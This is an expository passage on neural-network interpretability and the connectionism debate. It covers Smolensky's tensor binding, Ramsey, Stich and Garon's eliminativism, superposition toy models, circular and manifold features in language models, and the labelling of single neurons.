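| Red 4, circle 2 | (3, 1, 3, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
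| Red 6 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |

In the third row, red gets through without a circle, although the first two rows alone might suggest that it needs one. The exact rule for the neurons is simply to subtract 2 and drop the negatives. We can translate this rule into colours and shapes, but the translation has to mention all four concepts at once and is worse than the original.

Smolensky treats concepts as approximations rather than fictions, comparing them to classical mechanics, which engineers rightly still use although quantum mechanics is more exact. He expects the approximation to be close when someone consciously follows a rule and rough when they rely on intuition.

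### Thoughts that share their parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), found little new in this. Theories of speech and vision had long used features smaller than concepts, and in their view Smolensky had merely sliced the representations thinner. They cared about whether the slices combine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Abilities to think come in families like this, a property they call systematicity.
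2. A system of symbols explains why. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a process that can handle one can handle the other.
3. A network could have either ability without the other, so if the mind were just a network, the families would be a coincidence.
4. The mind is therefore not a network at the level of thoughts, although a network might be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

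Adding up directions for "dog", "chased" and "cat" certainly won't do, because the sum is the same whoever does the chasing. Smolensky published a way round this in 1990, which is to multiply each concept by its role before adding. Let dog be (1, 1) and cat (1, −1), and let the roles of chaser and chased also be (1, 1) and (1, −1). To bind a concept to a role, multiply each entry of the first by each entry of the second:

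dog chases cat: (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)

cat chases dog: (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

The two thoughts now differ. We can find the chaser by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (1, 1), the vector for dog, in the first case and (1, −1), the vector for cat, in the second. We can recover the dog exactly even though no neuron stands for it.

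Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the dog isn't *in* (2, 0, 0, 2) as a word is in a sentence, and that something absent can't cause anything. But a later layer could take the same averages and act on the result. Whether it does depends on the network, not on how we define "in". *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models offered by then as answers to the challenge, and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met it. This is partly because, if a network does build parts that combine, Fodor and Pylyshyn can call it an implementation of symbols.

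Today's language models cope easily with reversed sentences like these. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks holds that such abilities require parts that combine. If they are right about that, the models must contain such parts, which is a reason to try to explain them from inside. But this only infers from behaviour that the parts exist, and doesn't locate them.

### A network that stores sixteen sentences

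Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, there are no beliefs. They explicitly leave open whether it does work that way, and remark that critics of connectionism may prefer to argue that, since there are beliefs, human memory does not work like such a network.

Their first premise is that everyday explanation, as they describe it, treats beliefs as separate states that have content and cause things. For example, someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough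 to conclude that the butler is lying, but we assume there is a fact about which of them Clouseau actually used.

The second premise is that some networks contain nothing that could play this part. To show this, they trained Network A, which has 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, to classify sentences as true or false. Eight of the inputs encode the subject ("dogs" is 11000011) and the other eight encode the rest of the sentence ("have fur" is 00001111). An output near 1 means true and one near 0 means false. They trained it on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified two new sentences correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

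Network A has 73 adjustable numbers. Judging "Dogs have fur" involves 41 of them, since a weight on an input of 0 contributes nothing, and each of the 41 also helps to judge other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence played a role in an answer. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many, widespread places, and none of the differences could be identified as the fact about fish, whereas in a conventional database one could point to the added entry.

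The last step concerns when the failure of a theory shows that the things it described don't exist. Copernicus and Galileo showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that the planets don't exist. Chemists concluded that phlogiston doesn't exist because nothing in the new theory resembled it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be rejected in the same way as phlogiston, though they admit that such cases are a matter of judgement.

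The comparison between A and B is weaker if the two training runs began from different random weights, because the networks would probably have differed throughout even without the extra sentence. Networks that compute the same function often differ in this way. A fairer test would start from A's trained weights and look for the smallest change that adds the fact about fish without changing the other answers.

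There is also more structure in Network A than they allow. Before it applies σ, each hidden neuron adds up a contribution from the subject, a contribution from the predicate and a constant. The contribution from "dogs" is the same four numbers in every sentence about dogs. Three such lists for the animals and seven for the predicates, plus the constants, account exactly for what the hidden neurons receive in all 16 sentences. So Network A has identifiable, reusable parts for *dogs* and for *fur*. What it seems to lack is a part for *dogs have fur*, whose truth depends on how the two contributions interact in the rest of the calculation. (The parts are this tidy because Ramsey and colleagues put subject and predicate in separate inputs. Nobody does a language model that favour.)

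### Do activations supply the missing parts?

Several critics replied that the search for beliefs had been in the wrong place, and that a belief might be a pattern of activity across the hidden neurons. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden neurons take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). These values are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, and each sentence produces a different point.

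Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern disappears when the input changes, and a network has only one at a time. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. Critics then suggested that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions last but aren't separate. The same weights underlie all of them, so we can't say that the disposition for the belief about the hotel was at work and the one for the belief about the train was not.

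The activation proposal fails as an account of stored knowledge for this reason. But to explain a particular answer, we need to know what was active when the network gave it, so it doesn't matter that the activity was brief. A single pattern can also carry more than one thought at a time. The pattern (3, 1, 3, 1), for example, carried red at strength 4 and circle at strength 2.

The question about Clouseau has an answer in this code. Suppose red's direction stands for "the hotel is closed" and circle's for "the train isn't running", and a later neuron signals a lie when the two strengths add up to more than 3. With (3, 1, 3, 1) the total is 6, so the neuron signals a lie. Removing the train leaves (2, 2, 2, 2) and a total of 4, so it still signals a lie. Removing the hotel instead leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) and a total of 2, so it doesn't. The hotel was enough by itself and the train wasn't, even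 though both were spread over all four neurons. This network is invented, so it doesn't prove that any trained network works this way, but it does show that the question can have a clear answer when the code is distributed.

Transformers weaken the objection further, because they can use the vectors of earlier word fragments when processing later ones. If a user mentions that the car keys are in the refrigerator, that information stays available in the activations for the rest of the conversation, with no change to the weights. But what the model learned about kangaroos in training is stored in the weights. The critics' reply doesn't cover knowledge stored there, so the original challenge still applies to it.

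Even if no part of a network stores a single belief, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Radu Bogdan denies that everyday psychology is committed to any particular architecture of the mind. He sees it as a social practice of sharing information about one another, not a rough theory of what is in our heads. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate tables and chairs either, yet nobody infers that there are none. These replies defend the use of the word "belief", but they don't establish which belief Clouseau used. An auditor who asks why a model refused a loan is asking that kind of question.

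### From concepts to attitudes

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in AI*, argues that investigators who could list every concept active in a language model would still need to know its attitudes to whole propositions: what it believes, what it wants, and how probable it takes various things to be. People explain one another mainly in these terms, and Chalmers expects them to be central to explaining AI systems too. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all a system's relevant attitudes.

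A list that contains "dog", "cat" and "chase" falls short of this in two ways. It doesn't show who chases whom, which is the problem Smolensky's multiplication addresses. It also doesn't show whether the model treats the chase as a fact, a goal or part of a story. Binding the concepts together solves only the first problem. To solve the second, an investigator has to find out what the model does with the bound content, for example whether it later relies on that content to answer factual questions. The unused postcode in loan network A would likewise appear in a list of the network's concepts but not in a true account of its reasons.

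This raises the standard for internal explanation considerably, but not every explanation has to meet it. To learn that a loan model relies on postcode, a bank needs to identify only one concept and its effect on the model's output, not log everything the model represents as true.

### Is a large network too complex to have useful parts?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that researchers will learn much about networks by taking them apart. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from a great many interactions and doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They argue that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also consider the results of years of effort disappointing.

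A complex system can still have useful parts. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. The rule doesn't mention movement, but a pattern of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and another pattern, the eater, can destroy a glider in four steps. People who know about these patterns can predict much of what happens without computing each cell. In principle, someone could build a chess computer from such patterns. It might need around 10¹³ cells and would look like a haze of dots to an uninformed observer, but an observer who knew what it was could predict its next move by thinking about chess.

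The example also shows that finding the parts can take a lot of luck or insight. Predictions about gliders hold only "usually", because stray debris can break a glider.

The comparison with weather only partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Forecasters don't follow individual molecules, but they measure pressure and temperature, which are quantities inside the system. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend working from the top down, with methods that find and adjust patterns of activation spread over many neurons. So they object to building up an explanation from the smallest pieces, but their position allows explanations that use distributed internal units. Researchers also have an advantage over meteorologists because they can rerun a network on the same input with one number changed.

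The point about compression is harder to answer. A short account of a complicated system leaves something out, as the circuits that Barez and colleagues describe do. This is acceptable to someone relying on the average case, but not to someone who needs to rule out a rare and dangerous action, because the omitted part may be what produces it.

### What is left for experiment

Philosophical argument alone cannot establish whether a particular trained network has parts that explain its behaviour. But experiments could contradict what several of these claims imply.

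| Claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Smolensky: concepts describe intuitive processing only approximately | A short set of rules about concepts predicts the activations exactly |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: systematic abilities need parts that combine | A network handles reversed sentences reliably, and a thorough search finds no reusable parts that affect its answers |
| Ramsey and colleagues: in such networks, no separate part stores one proposition | Someone removes one fact and leaves unrelated facts intact |
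| Hendrycks and Hiscott: large networks resist short mechanistic accounts | A short account predicts nearly all of a large model's behaviour on new inputs |

The third test is harder to apply than it sounds because it depends on what counts as unrelated. A network that no longer encodes the proposition that dogs have fur should probably also answer differently when asked whether they shed hair. The second test can never be conclusive, because the search might have missed something. Both tests are easier to apply when the directions for different concepts are perpendicular, as in the four-neuron code, where removing the train left the hotel unchanged. But four neurons allow only four perpendicular directions, and a language model may well have more concepts than neurons.

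## How many concepts can share few neurons

A layer has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has neurons, but far more fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance, such as within five degrees of a right angle, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. However, nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so each concept shows up faintly when we measure the others.

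Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, despite this interference. Elhage and colleagues studied when storing the extra features is beneficial by training networks small enough to visualise.

### The toy model

The input x lists the strengths of n features. Each feature is absent (strength 0) with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter list h, with only m numbers, and then rebuild the original:

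h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W has one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. We read each feature off h by multiplying by Wᵀ, in the same way that we read red off the four neurons. So the number in row i and column j of WᵀW is how strongly feature j registers on the reading for feature i. The constants b can raise or lower each reading.

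Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by how important each feature is:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and left out the other 15. Storing more features than there are dimensions never improves a purely linear network, because the harm from interference is at least as great as the benefit of the extra features. With the ReLU, the result was the same as long as every feature was always active. But as the features became sparser, meaning that each was active less often, the network began to store extra ones, starting with the less important features, which it placed in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

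An opposite pair stores two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the readings are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. If both features are 0.8, they cancel and both readings are 0.

Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to be active at the same time. If there are five features and each is active 5 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of inputs contain no active feature, 20 per cent contain exactly one, and only 2 per cent contain two or more. If each feature is active half the time, 81 per cent of inputs contain two or more. A code that handles single features well but pairs badly would therefore handle most inputs well in the first case and most inputs badly in the second. Elhage and colleagues found that, as sparsity changes, a feature tends to jump between having no direction, sharing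 a dimension and having a dimension to itself.

### Five concepts in two numbers

With five equally important features, two dimensions and 5 per cent activity, training arranges the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If every direction has length 1, the interference between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others.

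| Active features, each at strength 1 | Readings before ReLU | Output, b = 0 | Output, b = −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the ReLU sets the negative interference to zero. The two false readings of 0.31 remain. A negative bias can remove those too, but it also lowers the true reading to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this. A length of about 1.2 with a bias of −0.45 gives readings of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, but a feature at strength 0.5 then reads only 0.28. The trained networks ended up with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

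The output in the last row is wrong. It shows feature 2, which is absent, and with the bias it shows neither of the features that are present. The directions for 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction for 2. The two hidden numbers are therefore the same as if feature 2 were active alone at strength 0.62, so no other way of reading h would help. At 5 per cent activity this kind of collision affects only about one input in a hundred and barely raises the average error, but it matters more to an auditor worried about rare cases.

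Interference also makes it harder to edit one concept without affecting the others. If only feature 2 is active and we erase everything along feature 1's direction, the reading for feature 2 (with no bias) drops from 1 to 0.90 and the reading for feature 3 rises from 0.31 to 0.56. So even if removing one fact from a network slightly shifts unrelated facts, the network may still have had a separate part for the removed fact.

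Superposition can be partly visible in a network's outputs. It makes the output for one feature depend slightly on many other features, rather than on that feature alone, so an attacker can change the output by nudging all of them at once in the most damaging direction. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to blame superposition for the similar weakness of real networks, and they considered it very unclear how much of the toy model carries over to them. By 2026 it was also disputed whether researchers had correctly interpreted the evidence for superposition in real networks.

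### Turning the axes

The toy model assumes that each feature has a direction and that the directions of active features add up, as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . This is called the linear representation hypothesis. There is good reason to expect it, since most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying and adding, and a later layer can read off a direction in one such step. A well-known piece of evidence is that, with the word vectors of some models, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

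Even if the hypothesis is true, the neurons may not show where the directions are. Let O be a rotation, and replace W with OW. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

because Oᵀ rotates everything back. In the pentagon, suppose feature 1 lies along the first axis, so that it produces h = (1, 0). After a turn of 30° it produces (0.87, 0.50). Both neurons now respond to it, yet every output is the same as before, because the angles between the directions haven't changed. This is a special case of the trick with the invertible matrix Q that Braun, Grant and Saxe used. In a linear stage like this one, nothing about the function marks one set of axes as the true one, so an investigator who studies the neurons one at a time is studying an arbitrary choice.

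A nonlinearity in the hidden layer changes this, because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose feature A is (1, 0) and feature B is (0, 1). A ReLU leaves both unchanged. If we rotate both features by 45°, A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU then changes B to (0, 0.71), which has a component of 0.5 along each of the rotated directions. The network can no longer distinguish B from a half-strength mixture of A and B. Keeping features on the neuron axes avoids this confusion, so training can favour that arrangement.

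When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU in the hidden layer of their toy model, with ten features and five neurons, many neurons each came to represent a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds. But these networks were the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, and the hidden ReLU only hindered the model. When the model was given hidden biases, training raised them all until the ReLU had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that a nonlinearity can favour aligning features with individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that this will happen in a real network.

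### Why a neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition would produce them, because five features can't each have their own neuron when there are only two. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

In the four-neuron code for coloured shapes, for example, every neuron responds to red, blue, circle and square, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. A rotation would give each concept its own neuron. No rotation can do that for the pentagon, so the two cases need different remedies, although the neurons in both respond to several concepts.

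A neuron may also respond to several concepts because the calculation requires it. For example, a network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. Someone who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both, and might conclude that the network had too few neurons to give each variable its own.

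A neuron that seems to represent several concepts may represent a single one that the investigator hasn't thought of. For example, a neuron that responds to ice, wet leaves and spilled oil looks polysemantic until someone suggests "slippery". Similarly, Claflin (2026) suggests in *Feature Integration Spaces* that a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing what the two mean together, as in "fashionably late".

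### When features combine

Claflin's suggestion casts doubt on the assumption that the effects of features add up. For example, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". Likewise, in the house-price network, a garden and a station together added more than the sum of their separate effects.

Claflin looked for such combinations in a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. A sparse autoencoder first approximated the layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of 50,000. Claflin then used a second component to predict what this sum missed, using weighted sums of the features and products of pairs of features, fᵢfⱼ. A product is zero unless both features are active, so it can represent an effect that they have only in combination.

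Training the two components together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3 per cent, from 0.275 to 0.162, but little of this seems to come from the products. In an earlier version, which added the second component to a finished dictionary, weighted sums accounted for 95.5 per cent of the correction and products for 4.5 per cent. Claflin also measured how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. In the jointly trained version, the weighted sums alone reduced this change by 50.9 per cent, the products alone by 8.6 per cent, and both together by 51.9 per cent. Much of the improvement from the weighted sums might have been possible with a larger dictionary and no new theory.

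The direct test for interactions used texts that were either formal or casual and either emotional or neutral. Claflin adjusted one of 7,500 combination features and found that its effect on formal and emotional vocabulary was more than the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence, because the feature was picked for responding strongly to these same kinds of text. It still leaves open the possibility of interactions, which a list of directions with their separate effects would miss.

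### Days on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction in the first place. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are as far apart as possible, although Sunday is the day before Monday. A circle puts every day next to its real neighbours. If Monday is day 0, then day a has the coordinates

(cos(360° × a/7), sin(360° × a/7))

and going forward two days is a turn of about 103°. Neither coordinate means much alone. The first, for example, is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

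*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that separates such cases from bundles of simple features. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way, and a list of dog breeds in the second. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate always gives information about the other.

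They searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, which ranked 9th out of 1,000 groups on their measure of irreducibility, the years of the twentieth century (15th) and the months (28th). They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and couldn't say whether few exist or their method missed them.

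A model that has a circle can't necessarily calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of a day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activations at that word with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations at that word. They concluded that the circle was the basic unit of the calculation.

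*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, points to a different calculation. It found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, it tended to answer 14. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum. Copying the activations from such questions into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

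The two sets of experiments are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the activations at the word for the day or month, which changed the input to the sum. That would change the answer whether the model rotates a circle or adds two numbers, so their intervention shows that the model uses the information on the circle, but not how it uses it.

The addition uses circles too, but of a different size, so someone who had only plotted the months would have predicted the wrong mechanism. Feucht and colleagues found features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The numbers 4, 14 and 24, for instance, share a point on the circle of ten, so the position gives the last digit. Just 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of its MLP, compute these features for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The researchers had to enlarge the features tenfold to steer the answers with them, which suggests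 that the features may not be the whole mechanism.

The space between the days is also easy to misread as continuous time. Engels and colleagues noticed a shift that suggests this reading: "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

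The gaps between days on the ring also stayed empty when prompts expressed uncertainty about the day. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved from one day's position towards the centre of the ring instead of along it towards the other day. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the ring as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They point out that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

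### Counting along a curve

The number of characters in a line of text is a clearer case of a continuous quantity. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of fixed width, and to predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

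The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. Such a curve, or a similar surface, is called a manifold. A simple linear probe still predicts the count from the activations very well (R² = 0.985), even though the model does not store it as an amount along one direction. If the points lay on a straight line, readings along any direction would only rise or fall steadily, so a later neuron could detect "more than 42" but not "about 42". If the curve bends enough, readings along some direction can peak near 42 and be lower on both sides.

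The curve also shows interference. If each count had its own dimension, the model would need 150 dimensions. Fitting the counts into six makes distant counts overlap, so the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises again. The pentagon shows the same interference on a smaller scale, with similarities of 0.31 and −0.81.

Gurnee and colleagues describe this representation in two ways. The first uses ten features from a learned dictionary, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with about two active at a time. The second uses a single curve, with the count as the position along it. Both descriptions reproduce the activations well, but the curve makes the next step of the computation much easier to see. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so it lines up, at a certain offset, with a similar curve for the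 line width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions much only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the count within that subspace changed where the model broke the line.

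A list of single directions isn't false in this case, but it breaks one variable into ten pieces, a drawback that Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. Someone reading the pieces separately could easily miss what they are for. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar position features in openly available models, and reports that automatically written labels for them often miss their role in counting. But Gurnee and colleagues could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to look for, and nobody has such a ready-made scale for most concepts.

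### One picture, two networks

Directions, circles and curves are all ways of storing a concept once. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley suspect that ordinary training instead leaves a concept in redundant, tangled pieces, which they call a "fractured entangled" representation.

Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The input is a pixel's position and the output is its colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the picture. The picture shows the network's entire behaviour, since there are no other inputs to try. We can draw each hidden neuron the same way, by colouring every pixel according to the neuron's activation there.

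One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and a program mutated the networks that drew them. Over many generations, this produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network with the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

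| | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right symmetry | appears early and persists | appears only in the output |
| Hidden neurons | orderly patterns, some for the eyes, nose or mouth | a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns |
| Changing one weight | opens the mouth or makes the skull wink | distorts the skull and usually breaks its symmetry |

Results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side and changes nothing else.

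The rotation argument implies that the trained network might contain the same tidy features on different axes. When the researchers redrew its layers along the directions of greatest variation, the layers looked only slightly tidier. They also changed weights in random combinations, and the evolved skull kept its symmetry while the trained one did not. Symmetry is a good test because any weighted sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric. If the trained layer were a rotated copy of the evolved one, all its neurons would look symmetric too. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLUs.

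The experiment is more convincing about these networks than about large models. It covers three pictures, each network learned from a single image, and tidiness was judged mostly by eye. For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely largely on behaviour. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but its answers don't show whether it has one procedure for adding or several that together cover more cases.

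Later work shows that gradient descent doesn't always produce such disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized internals for these pictures within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for being compressible as well as for drawing the right picture. The network trained this way to draw a butterfly has visibly more regular neurons than one trained without the reward, but draws nearly the same picture. A short, correct account of the internals may therefore exist for only one of these two networks, and their outputs give almost no indication of which one.

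The reward also sped up learning, which a behavioural test can measure. Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a task where a network typically memorizes its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With the reward and a standard penalty on large weights, the network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as with the penalty alone. This fits the idea that regular internals help a network generalize, but doesn't prove it, because the reward could have sped up learning in some other way.

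## Reading single neurons and training probes

A single neuron is the simplest internal unit to study. Researchers can record its activation at every word of a text without training a second network to find it. If most neurons each had one describable function, we could explain a network in terms of its own parts.

### Labelling a neuron and scoring the label

To label a neuron, researchers run the network on a large collection of texts or images and pick out the ones that activate the neuron most. A person or a language model then writes a short label describing what these have in common. In 2023 an OpenAI project automated the labelling and added a test. A language model receives the label and a passage, and guesses the neuron's activation at each word fragment. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and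 about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Titanic" and weakly to "ferry":

| | They | watched | Titanic | on | the | ferry | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Guess from "ships and boats" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Guess from "the Titanic" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

The label "ships and boats" covers everything that excites the neuron, but it scores lower because it wrongly predicts a strong response to the ferry. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the neuron may have no simple function, the labeller may have missed the function, or the simulator may have misapplied a good label.

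### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers in this field studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In the OpenAI project, about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

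Even a convincing label could mislead. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one dataset seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences for the same neuron in another dataset had a different theme. Any ordinary dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible sentences, so the label partly described the dataset. Directions that combine many neurons produced the same illusion, so studying them instead of single neurons doesn't avoid the problem.

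Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, as the toy model of superposition does, and began training second networks to separate those concepts.

### Were the classic examples misread?

Nick Cammarata worked on several of these early studies at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its own evidence. He presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis.

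He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If so, this is another case like the "slippery" neuron, where the investigator hadn't thought of the right concept.

Another classic example was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next. They thought this was superposition, with the network storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But this storage is useful only if something later retrieves "car", and Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published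 example.

He also explains the illegible last layer differently, blaming the weak tools of the time and faults in InceptionV1's design that made its later layers overflow. When he retrained the network with ordinary later improvements to the architecture, but kept the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. We would have expected the smallest versions to have the most neurons that respond to unrelated things if networks combine such things when they run out of neurons, but this was not what happened.

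This is good evidence that a network short of neurons can group related things instead of packing unrelated ones together, but weaker evidence about networks someone else has already trained. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, and an auditor has to explain the network as it is.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

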